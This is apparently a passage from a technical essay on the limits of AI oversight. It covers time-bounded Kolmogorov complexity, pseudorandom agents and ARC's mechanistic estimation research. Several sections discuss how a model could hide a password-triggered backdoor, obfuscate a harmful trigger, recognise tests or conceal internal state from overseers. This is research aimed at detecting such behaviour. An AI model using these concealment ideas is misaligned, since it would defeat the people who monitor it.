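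Past accuracy is the most direct evidence for deference. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 6,623 randomly chosen claims, and the overseer can check them all. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 99% confidence that the agent's true accuracy on such claims is within two percentage points of the observed figure. This result again does not depend on the agent's complexity, and it requires the same assumptions as the earlier sampling argument.

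An accurate record of this kind is not enough. If half of all claims are true, an agent that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 has a perfect record but doesn't help the overseer tell which claims are true. The overseer should also check that the agent's log loss is lower than the overseer's own on the same claims. Even then, a good record on claims the overseer can check may not carry over to harder claims.

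Sometimes the evidence for trusting one agent is that another agent trusts it. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* tells a parable about a mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor does. The advisor believes it because her own advisor did, and so on through an infinite past. Each has established that the one before reasons soundly, but nobody has proved the theorem. The post suggests requiring each person to state how many steps separate them from the proof. Anyone who relies on a person 1,584 steps from the proof must report at least 1,585, so every chain has to end with someone who checked the proof.

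A reader replied that ordinary probabilities would be enough, since each extra link would weaken the chain. If every link is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 links in a chain hold is about 37%. This works for finite chains, but the links must still lead back to a check. An overseer who trusts a model because a second model approved it needs independent evidence that the second model's approvals are reliable.

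An agent can also defer to its later self. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute for longer. Logical inductors have a property called self-trust, which means roughly that a logical inductor's present probability for a statement, conditional on its future probability being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9, even though it cannot yet calculate that future probability. The guarantee holds only in the limit of long running times, and it does not extend to trusting a different agent.

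### Is this ordinary uncertainty?

A reviewer with the model's weights has enough information to calculate its answer to any question. Standard probability theory would then give that answer a probability of 1, even if the reviewer has not done the calculation. This might suggest that overseers need a new theory of uncertainty before they can trust any of the methods above.

Wyeth argued in November 2025 that being unable to process information is, for practical purposes, the same as not having it. He imagines a neuroscientist who watches a live recording of someone's brain and tries to predict what they will say next. The recording is too detailed for her best model to process in time, so she uses a simpler model that works from a few summary features. Wyeth says she is in essentially the same position as if her sensors had recorded only those features, and is uncertain about whatever she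 does not have time to analyse.

He thinks the same is true of neural networks. People can run a network on any input, but they do not know which inputs it will receive, so they test it and generalise, much as a psychologist would. If he is right, the arguments from sampling and past accuracy need no special justification when the agent is a neural network.

The analogy is weaker when tests cannot find the unknown behaviour. Suppose a network misbehaves when it receives a password, and its weights contain the password only in a scrambled form that the network can compare with an input but nobody can feasibly unscramble. A trillion random tests would almost certainly miss the password. The neuroscientist could do better with sharper sensors, but the overseer already has a perfect copy of the weights and, with enough computing time, could find the password without new observations.

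Wyeth could reply that the overseer is uncertain whether a password exists and should assign that a probability, as with any other unknown. That is reasonable, but an overseer who treats the unread part of the weights as missing data still doesn't learn how much more computation would help, or whether an agent with more computing power could find the password first. Wyeth sees some value in studying which computations people can safely delegate to an AI system, although he doubts that this is the main obstacle to building a safe one.

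## Overseers with limited computing time

The limits so far assume that an overseer already knows everything it could work out in principle. Real overseers have limited time to compute, so they may be able to confidently believe far less than these limits allow.

Suppose an agent answers a billion yes/no questions by expanding a 256-bit seed with a *cryptographic pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the generator's code takes 5,000 bits to describe, the record of answers has a complexity of only about 5,300 bits. An overseer with unlimited time could try all 2^256 seeds. After a few hundred answers, almost certainly only one seed would still fit, and the overseer could predict every later answer. But at a billion billion seeds a second, trying them all would take more than 10^51 years.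 An overseer without that much time loses about one bit on each answer, a billion bits in total, and guesses about half of the answers right.

Factoring raises the same problem with a single number. Let N be the product of two random primes of 1,024 bits each. A short program can find the primes by trying every possible divisor, so they add almost no information to N. But even the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, would need roughly 2^112 operations, which would take over 100 million years at a billion billion operations a second.

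### Descriptions that have to run in time

An obvious fix is to count only programs that finish within a time limit. **Time-bounded complexity**, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The limit t usually grows as some fixed power of the length of x. Complexity theorists call this *polynomial time*, and "fast" below means the same thing.

Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, also describe versions that allow coin tosses. Imagine a sender with unlimited time who wants to send x to a receiver with only t steps:

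- If the receiver tosses no coins, the sender needs K^t(x) bits.
- If the receiver can toss coins in private and must recover x with a probability of at least 2/3, the sender needs rK^t(x) bits.
- If both can see the same public coin tosses, pK^t(x) bits are enough for at least two-thirds of the possible tosses.

Each of these numbers is at most as large as the one before. Even with public coins, most strings are incompressible.

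Levin proposed a measure without a fixed time limit, Kt(x), which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. One extra bit of length therefore increases the total as much as doubling the running time does. Allowing programs to be one bit longer also doubles the number that a search has to try. Lu and Oliveira give a version of this measure, rKt, for programs that toss coins. If the solution to a logical puzzle has an rKt of k bits given the puzzle, a search can find it in about 2^k · n steps, where n is the length of the puzzle.

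All these measures count the time needed to unpack a description, but not the time needed to find it. The seeded record has a K^t of only about 5,300 bits because the generator is fast. Time-bounded complexity therefore does not explain why the overseer fails to predict the record, although it tightens the coding bound for other outputs.

### The coding bound for fast overseers

The proof of the coding bound used a codebook, and a fast program has no time to write out a codebook for every possible 10,000-bit output. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, gives a quicker method for an overseer who can rapidly calculate cumulative probabilities, meaning the total probability of all outputs up to a given one in alphabetical order. Each output gets a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, in that order, with a width equal to its probability. The codeword specifies a point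 in the stretch, and the decoder finds the output by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Up to small terms, and with a slightly more generous time limit on the left,

K^t(x) ≤ K^t(P) − log P(x)

Fortnow shows that an overseer can calculate cumulative probabilities quickly exactly when it can quickly calculate the probability of each bit given the bits before it. Language models make predictions in much the same way, so the bound covers a small model acting as an overseer. Since K^t(x) can be much larger than K(x), the bound can put a much lower ceiling on a fast overseer's confidence.

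Some overseers can simulate the agent, producing examples of what it might do, but cannot calculate how probable a given output is. Simulating can be easy even when calculating probabilities is hard, if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. For a one-way function f, a simulation can pick x at random and print f(x) followed by x. Anyone who could quickly calculate the probability of each bit of x from f(x) could recover x one bit at a time, and so reverse the function.

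To prove a limit on what an overseer can achieve by simulation, we need a fast version of Levin's coding theorem. Levin's proof does not provide one because it relies on an unlimited search. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) instead uses a random list of coin-toss sequences. If a simulation prints an output with probability δ, a fraction δ of all coin-toss sequences lead to that output. A random list of somewhat more than 1/δ sequences will almost certainly include at least one for every output with probability at least δ. Specifying the position of a suitable sequence in the list takes little more than log(1/δ) bits, and running the simulation on that sequence prints the output.

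The decoder needs the same list, which is far too long to include in the description, so Antunes and Fortnow use a generator that produces an equally good list from a short seed. To guarantee that the generator exists, they assume that some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits are given the answers to certain very hard problems. With public coins, the sender and receiver can take the list from the coin tosses, and the assumption is unnecessary. Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022) proved this version in *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*.

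The guarantees for an n-bit output that a fast simulation prints with probability δ are:

| Measure | Guaranteed upper bound, in bits | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| K, no time limit | log(1/δ) + O(1) | None |
| K^t, no coins | log(1/δ) + O(log n) | The circuit assumption above |
| pK^t, public coins | log(1/δ) + O(log n) | None |
| rKt, private coins, running time added | About 2 log(1/δ) + O(log n) | None |
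| Kt, no coins, running time added | (n/δ)^ε for any ε > 0, at infinitely many lengths n | EXP ≠ BPP |

The public-coin result limits an overseer who simulates in much the same way that the original bound limits one who calculates. If an output has a pK^t of a million bits, a fast simulation with a short description produces it with a probability of only about 2^−1,000,000, times a factor that grows polynomially with the running time.

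The last row comes from *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2026). The paper shows that the guarantee in the table is equivalent to EXP ≠ BPP, which means that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve everything that deterministic ones can solve in exponential time. It also shows that a much weaker guarantee is equivalent to EXP ≠ BPP. Suppose a fast randomised program prints the same n-bit string almost every time. One would expect some deterministic program to print that string too, with its length plus the logarithm of its running time at least slightly less than n. Proving this, even if only for infinitely many n, would prove EXP ≠ BPP.

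### The best fast model of a pseudorandom agent

Fortnow's main theorem covers the seeded agent. Let D be the distribution of the generator's n-bit output for a random seed, and U the distribution of n fair coin tosses. An overseer who treats the answers as coin tosses has an excess loss of n minus the length of the seed. In the example that is 999,999,744 bits, so it seems the overseer could do far better.

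By the theorem, any fast overseer μ that does at least as well as U on the generator's output must assign almost the same probabilities as U. For every c, the divergence of μ from U is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough. The overseer may use a large amount of stored data, such as the weights of a trained network, as long as the amount is polynomial in n. Fortnow also requires that μ never give any output an extremely small probability, which holds for typical neural networks. Without this condition, μ is still statistically close to U.

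For the proof, let f(x) be the overseer's loss on x minus the n bits that U would lose. The average of f over fair coin tosses is the divergence of μ from U, which is never negative. The average of f over the generator's output is the difference between the two excess losses, which is zero or less by assumption. The overseer can calculate f quickly, so if the two averages differed noticeably, f would be a fast test for telling the generator's output from coin tosses. No such test exists, so the averages are almost equal and the divergence is almost zero. The same argument shows that no fast overseer can do better than U by more than a negligible amount.

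This result also lets the overseer be confident that any property a fast test can check is almost exactly as common in the generator's output as in real coin tosses. For example, the overseer can be more than 99.99% sure that between 4,800 and 5,200 of the next 10,000 answers will be "yes". Treating the agent as random gives reliable probabilities for every such property, even though the agent is deterministic and has a short description.

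A good fast model may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Fortnow gives the example of data made up of encrypted messages, each followed by its original, where the cipher uses a fixed key. A model with the key built in can predict each original from its encrypted version. The key is only a few hundred bits long, but learning it from the pairs would mean breaking the cipher. An overseer could therefore have enough memory and computing speed to run the right model and still have no practical way to find it.

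### Information that is easier to use in one direction

With unlimited time, two objects contain the same amount of information about each other, apart from a logarithmic term. This symmetry can fail under a time limit. Anyone with the two primes can multiply them to get N, so K^t(N | primes) is close to zero. Suppose that no method can factor typical numbers of this size in fewer than 2^112 steps, and that the overseer can take at most 2^60 steps. Trying every program of up to k bits, for 2^60 steps each, takes about 2^(k+61) steps. If one of those programs printed the primes, the search would factor N, so k must be at least 51. An overseer who has N therefore needs a hint of at least 51 bits to get the primes in time.

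Kolmogorov suggested studying this question in the 1960s. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, connect it to cryptography. They consider pairs (x, y) that a fast randomised program generates, and ask whether

rK^t(x,y) ≈ rK^t(y) + rK^t(x|y)

holds for nearly all of them. Their theorem is that one-way functions exist exactly when this symmetry fails, with noticeable probability, for some program of this kind. In 2023 Hirahara and others had proved the corresponding result for public coins. For private coins they had managed only a version about one-way functions that resist somewhat slower attacks.

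For an overseer, y might be the agent's visible answer and x the hidden part of its state that led to it. If one-way functions exist, a fast agent can produce answers that fully determine its hidden state but give little practical help in computing it. If they do not exist, no fast program can reliably hide information this way. Hirahara and colleagues show that a fast procedure could then compress x, given y, to almost the theoretical minimum for nearly all pairs, at least for infinitely many lengths.

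The theorem concerns what *some* fast program can do, so it does not show that ordinary agents behave like ciphers. Even if cryptography is secure, an agent's hidden state might be easy to infer from its answers. A developer who wants to rely on this would need evidence about the particular agent.

### What the proofs of 2026 settled

AI systems proved several major conjectures in complexity theory in 2026, but the assumptions behind these results about overseers remain open. The proved conjecture closest to those assumptions is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). It concerns the *permanent* of a grid of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but with no minus signs. The Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that computing the permanent using only additions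 and multiplications takes more than any polynomial number of steps. A real computer can also work on the individual bits of the numbers, and it is still unknown whether this makes the permanent easy to compute.

P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, also remains unproved, since a proof would settle that open question by implying that the permanent is hard for real computers too. The existence of one-way functions would imply P ≠ NP, so it has not been proved either. P ≠ NP might be true even if one-way functions don't exist, because it requires only that some cases of a problem be hard, while cryptography needs a fast way to generate cases that are hard on average, together with their solutions.

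In October, OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture makes many optimisation problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than standard methods do. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, so NP-hardness rules out fast exact algorithms only if P ≠ NP. The proof helps to compare the difficulty of an overseer's tasks, but does not show that any of them is infeasible.

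These proofs do not establish EXP ≠ BPP or the circuit assumption of Antunes and Fortnow. The coding theorems for public and private coins need no assumption. Fortnow's theorem is conditional because pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

### How computation makes information usable

An overseer who computes the seed from the agent's first 10,000 answers gains almost no information, according to the law of information non-growth, but can then predict every later answer. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of information that reflects this improvement in prediction. It starts from the family of predictors that an observer can run. The usable information in X about Y is how much seeing X reduces the lowest average log loss on Y that any predictor in the family can achieve.

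If X is the agent's first 10,000 answers and Y is the next 1,000, an unrestricted family of predictors gets 1,000 bits of information about Y from X, while a family of fast predictors gets almost none. If someone with enough time replaces X with the seed, the fast predictors can get all 1,000 bits. Processing X has therefore created usable information, though not information in Shannon's or Kolmogorov's sense. The amount of usable information depends on the family, so it can differ between two overseers who have the same evidence but different computers.

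Marc Finzi and colleagues went further in 2026 by separating the structure that a limited observer can learn from what still looks random to that observer. They choose the probability model with the smallest sum of its own length and its average log loss on the data, considering only models that run within a time limit. They call the model's length the data's *epiplexity* and its average log loss the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity resembles *sophistication*, the part of a string's shortest description that captures structure and leaves out noise, but epiplexity also limits the model's running time.

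The seeded record has very low epiplexity and almost a billion bits of time-bounded entropy, like a record of coin tosses. A limited observer can learn more from a collection of strong chess games. A player with unlimited computing time could rely on the rules and an exhaustive search, but a player with little time needs to know a lot about positions. An overseer with little time may therefore need a *longer* description of an agent's behaviour than one with unlimited time, which is the main reason a small K can be misleading.

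Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, introduced in the 1980s, measures how much computation an object contains. *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (Bennett 2018) defines an object's depth as the least running time of any program that produces it and cannot be compressed by s bits or more. Considering all such programs, rather than only the shortest, makes depth less sensitive to small changes in the object or the choice of machine. A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a long time. A string of ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Random coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program just copies them out.

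Bennett also proved that a fast process cannot easily turn a shallow object into a deep one. This "slow growth law" is the computing-time counterpart of information non-growth. A trained model can be deep because, as Fortnow notes, training often takes months while an answer takes seconds or minutes. The weights store results that an overseer starting from the training data might not have time to reproduce.

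Depth also affects how long an overseer's checks take. Antunes and Fortnow define a related quantity, *computational depth*, as K^t(x) − K(x). Under their circuit assumption, a yes/no check is fast on average for every source of inputs that a fast program can sample if and only if its running time on each input is at most about exponential in that input's computational depth. Lu and colleagues proved the same result without the assumption, using pK^t in place of K^t. An agent would have to submit a deep input to stall such a check. A short, fast program can almost never produce one, but a large model might have one stored in its weights.

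### A gap in bits and a gap in time

An agent with a short description can still be hard to oversee. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation far more powerful than ours. Since the program produces all of it, the civilisation has a complexity of at most 400 bits. A single human is far more complex, because specifying a particular brain takes many more bits. If that person were the overseer, the complexity gap would be negative, yet they could not foresee what the civilisation would do.

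The figure of 400 bits is a guess, and the program would need an impossibly large computer. But some real systems have a milder form of the same property. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself on thousands of specialised chips. If its random choices came from a recorded seed, its millions of trained weights would be no more complex than the training program, the seed and a few settings together. A reviewer would still have to repeat the training to compute the weights from these.

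An overseer can therefore face two separate gaps. The gap in bits is the information about the agent that the overseer lacks, however long they think. The gap in time is the computation they would still need to use the information they have. With the 10,000 incompressible answers, the gap is entirely in bits, so a faster computer would not help. With the seeded agent, a few hundred answers practically close the gap in bits, but the overseer would still have to search through 2^256 seeds.

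A hint could make that search practical, though more observations of the seeded agent would not. If someone told the overseer 200 bits of the seed, only 2^56 possibilities would remain, and a machine that tried a trillion a second could finish in about 20 hours. The overseer would not have to trust the hint, because they could run the generator on the resulting seed and compare its output with the answers already recorded. A proof can also save time by replacing a long search with a short check.

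## What reading the agent's code and watching its training adds

A developer who oversees an AI model usually has something much better than a hint, because the model's weights are already on its disks. Suppose the reviewer gets the weights w of the billion-bit model. If the model makes no random choices, its output y on any input x satisfies

K(y | w, x) = O(1)

because one fixed instruction, "run w on x", produces y. If the model does make random choices, the reviewer also needs the seed. This closes the gap in bits, even for inputs that nobody has tried.

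The model's overall failure rate adds almost no information either, because "run w on every possible input and count the failures" is a short instruction, given a program that recognises failures. But there are about 10^30 inputs of 100 bits, and running the model on all of them would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion runs a second. Testing a random sample of n inputs is much faster, but it will probably miss any failure much rarer than one in n.

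The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, hopes to estimate such failure rates from the weights themselves. Michael Winer, one of its researchers, describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026):

1. Watch the model's training and detect each piece of structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn this structure into *advice*, a file that an estimating program can read.
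3. Give the program the weights, the advice and a description of the inputs the model will face, and have it estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to bring that estimate down.

The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a model's structure helps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and the structure shows that they are independent. If each condition holds on one input in a million, all three hold on one in 10^18. Finding a case by sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs, while estimating the three rates separately and multiplying them takes about three million runs.

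### The Matching Sampling Principle

The plan depends on a conjecture that the Center calls the Matching Sampling Principle. Let M be the network together with a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the network's weights. M's average output is the failure rate. Averaging M's output over 1/ε² random runs estimates this rate with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of M's output.

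The conjecture is that every network design has an estimator, G, that does at least as well by other means. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, that allows G to meet three conditions:

- It takes no more time than 1/ε² runs of M, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance.
- It is *mechanistic*.

As stated, this is too easy, because π could just be the failure rate. The Center therefore splits each input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks G to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. π can't hold the answers for all 2^100 possible 100-bit contexts, so it has to describe how the network works.

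The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, G may never assume that the inputs it has not examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose M outputs 1 on 100 different n-bit inputs, and π gives no reason to expect an average other than zero. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but G must estimate it as 100/2^n. If M outputs 1 on every input, the Center expects that a short explanation exists, and G needs that explanation before it can estimate 1. This rule is useful for overseeing an agent that might recognise tests, because G never treats good behaviour in a test as evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

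Even such a strict estimator could keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and a simple calculation predicts 50%. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. This gap might arise because only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If π specifies which ten bits matter, G can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer.

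### Counting prime factors

Winer illustrates mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function, λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the first N = 2^30 (about a billion) positive integers.

A sampler picks m numbers at random and averages λ over them. The typical error is 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 numbers.

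A mechanistic estimator could start by assuming that λ is +1 as often as −1, and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Before checking any numbers, it estimates the average as 0. After checking m of them, it still estimates each unchecked value as 0, because the assumptions make the checked values uninformative about the others. It therefore adds up the m values and divides by N, whereas a sampler would divide by m.

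If the assumption is right, the true average is about as far from zero as the average of N coin tosses, or roughly 1/√N = 0.00003. The first guess of 0 is then over 300 times as accurate as the sampler's estimate from 10,000 checks. If the assumption is wrong, the guess could be far off, and a few thousand checks would barely improve it, since each one moves the estimate by only a billionth.

Mathematicians have long known that the average of λ tends to zero. Winer notes that the other half of the assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the total of λ's values is not much larger than it would be if the values were unrelated, but that is enough for the estimate.

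The values are related because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i). An estimator that uses this rule can cancel terms in pairs until only a third of them are left. Advice is meant to supply rules of this kind.

### Random networks

The Center's best-developed result is about *multilayer perceptrons*, or MLPs. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output, over random inputs, of a particular network whose weights were chosen at random.

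They do this without running the network, by calculating an approximate distribution for each layer from that of the layer before, starting with the known distribution of the inputs. They describe each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders takes longer, but gives a more accurate answer if the network is wide enough.

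For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The best of the new algorithms takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial functions in the layers and values of ε² up to about 1/n².

In tests on networks 256 units wide, the best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because they are not optimised for the hardware.

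The advantage is greatest for rare events. One algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. An event that rare has about a 1% chance of appearing in that many samples.

A network of this width with four hidden layers has 327,680 random weights, which no short program can reproduce. Despite this complexity, the network can be summarized accurately. The randomness helps because general formulas work well for typical weights, but training makes weights atypical. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, which would cover training, to be much harder.

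Most of the other cases the Center has solved also involve random objects, such as the random logical formulas and permanents of random grids covered in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). The problem remains open even for random networks, since nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the number of layers grows along with the width. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), Hilton, Christiano and Wu offer at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers.

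The Center also tried to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a criterion a computer could check. Sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. The Center conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, with a finite sum. Researchers could then have had AI systems search for estimators with finite sums. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one form of the conjecture, which makes the main form very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the Matching Sampling Principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

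### Structure, noise and AlphaZero

If a method that works for random networks is badly wrong about a trained one, the Center expects to find a reason. Under its *No-Coincidence Principle*, a computation that behaves in a way one would not expect by chance has some structure that explains the behavior. Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that most mathematicians and physicists believe something similar. They would assume, for example, that someone can find out why simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table.

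Kolmogorov complexity supports a weak version of this principle. Suppose that only one network in 2^100 has some surprising property, and that a short program can check for it. You can then specify a network that has the property by its position in a list of all such networks, which takes about 100 bits fewer than writing out its weights. But producing the list could take longer than the age of the universe, and the network's position in the list does not explain why it has the property.

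Complexity also includes noise, which sophistication leaves out. The sophistication of a network x is the complexity K(S) of the simplest set S that contains x and for which K(S) + log |S| is close to K(x). In any such set, x looks like a random member.

For example, suppose a network has a million bits of weights, where the first half is random and the second half is a copy of it. Its complexity is about 500,000 bits. Its sophistication is tiny, because "all networks whose two halves match" is a very short description of a set in which this network is typical. An estimator that works for typical members of that set should work for this network too. Winer describes the aim as turning worst cases into average ones, by finding a set of networks among which a strange network looks ordinary.

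The description is useful only if someone can reconstruct the network from it in a reasonable time. AlphaZero's training program and seed are a short description of its weights, so with no time limit the weights have low sophistication as well. But an estimator that received only this description would have to repeat the whole training run to use it.

Winer suggests that advice about AlphaZero might consist of a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. The shortest would repeat the training. A longer one might save time by including the approximate value of each chess piece, and a still longer one might add common patterns of attack. Each addition would be structure that AlphaZero had to discover through computation. This is why the Center's work has turned to versions of complexity and sophistication that limit running time.

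*Competing with sampling* proposes something similar for networks in general. It suggests designing an estimator that works for every network with no shorter description that unpacks quickly, then giving the estimator the shortest such description of the trained network as advice. A footnote to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* warns that compressing the weights may not be enough. If the network starts by applying a one-way function to its weights, the useful structure may be in the result rather than the weights.

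### Why the finished code may not be enough

A finished network can also contain structure that no one can find. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way to scramble a program without changing what it does, is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no fast observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Roughly speaking, reading the scrambled code is no more useful than running it.

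Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it is given the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A tester who does not know the factors cannot write the input that triggers this. In ordinary code, the tester could look for the step that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. Scrambling the code could make that step impossible to find in practice.

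The Center therefore wants to watch the network being trained. As the model learns each new fact, an explaining algorithm would add it to the advice. Winer's examples are the fact that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer, and a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in Go. If the model later used such a fact in a harmful plan, the estimator would have it too.

The Center states this as a second version of its principle. For every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant factor longer than T and whose advice lets G match sampling, on average over T's random seeds. If E took as long as T, the total computing time would be twice that of ordinary training, which the Center considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

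This version is a claim that E exists, without a method for writing it. Watching training also helps only with structure that forms during training. If the model learned a program that somebody had already scrambled, the explaining algorithm might have only the scrambled program to work from.

G also has to take some of the advice on trust. Training might try a vast number of networks and keep one whose failure rate is unusually high by pure luck. E could report this, but the high rate would have no structural explanation that G could check. Allowing for such luck without trusting E would multiply G's running time by the length of θ, or about a billion for the reviewer's model, for the same reason that a model chosen because it passed a test needs more testing. The Center does not expect this much extra computation to be feasible, so it relies on E being accurate on average.

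### How long a faithful explanation must be

The Center intends its explanations for an algorithm to read, and expects that they may be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask whether an explanation can be both readable by people and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate all of the AI's output probabilities from it.

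Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives output y on input x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on x. Apart from constant and logarithmic terms, their theorem is

ℓ − log Q(y|x) ≥ K(y|x)

This applies the coding bound to the explanation instead of the overseer. If the right outputs are complex and the AI gives them high probability, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and understandable to people.

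The theorem does not support this conclusion for a single answer. An answer's complexity is at most about its length, so the theorem never requires an explanation of a one-page answer to be much longer than a page.

The bound is more restrictive if one explanation has to cover everything the agent does. Suppose a deterministic agent's answers to a long list of questions have a complexity of a billion bits, given the questions. A faithful explanation of the agent must then contain about a billion bits. Kolmogorov's guessers found about one bit per character in literature, so at that rate the explanation would be about a billion characters long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than five years of full-time work.

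A short explanation can also be useless. AlphaZero's training program and seed meet Suzuki and Wang's definition of a completely faithful explanation, but they would not help anyone understand how AlphaZero chooses a move. Suzuki and Wang list the theorem's lack of time limits as a limitation. An explanation that people can use in a reasonable time may have to be far longer than the minimum.

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, which their theorem allows. "The model never deletes payment records" is a short statement however complex the model is, although someone still has to establish that it is true.

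### What the Center has not solved

Even tiny trained networks are still very hard to explain. The Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The Center tests whether it fully understands a network by adding up surprise, measured in bits. If an explanation depends on checking a fact that had a one in 2^k chance of being true, the check adds k bits to the total. Any part of the network's accuracy that remains surprising adds more. The explanation is complete if the total is at most the number of bits of selection that training used to find the network.

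One network with ten parameters handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of its parameters, 4 bits for comparisons between coefficients, and about 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. Training plausibly had to select all 40 bits, so the Center counts this network as fully understood.

The largest network that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out that some of its units track the largest number so far, but could not explain most of the others. They would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

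Winer writes that the Center does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The Center has spent little time estimating behaviour over real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. It is willing to learn about these from samples, because no training process has shaped the world to look good. It also lacks a precise account of which outcomes count as good, and of how to detect an outcome that only looks good because someone has tampered with the cameras.

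A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points to a further difficulty. An explanation has limited room, so the explaining algorithm must leave out most of what does not affect the model's performance, but it must still reliably include any scheming, even scheming that never affects performance during training. Christiano has since replied that the Center has much clearer answers to most such questions than it did in 2025.

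Other researchers have become less ambitious about understanding networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on practical safety problems.

Christiano describes the Center's programme as two bets. The first is that the behaviour of trained networks has good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

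## Help from the agent: proofs, debate and questioning

An overseer who cannot explain an agent's answer can ask the agent to justify it. This can work even if the overseer could never have predicted the answer, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

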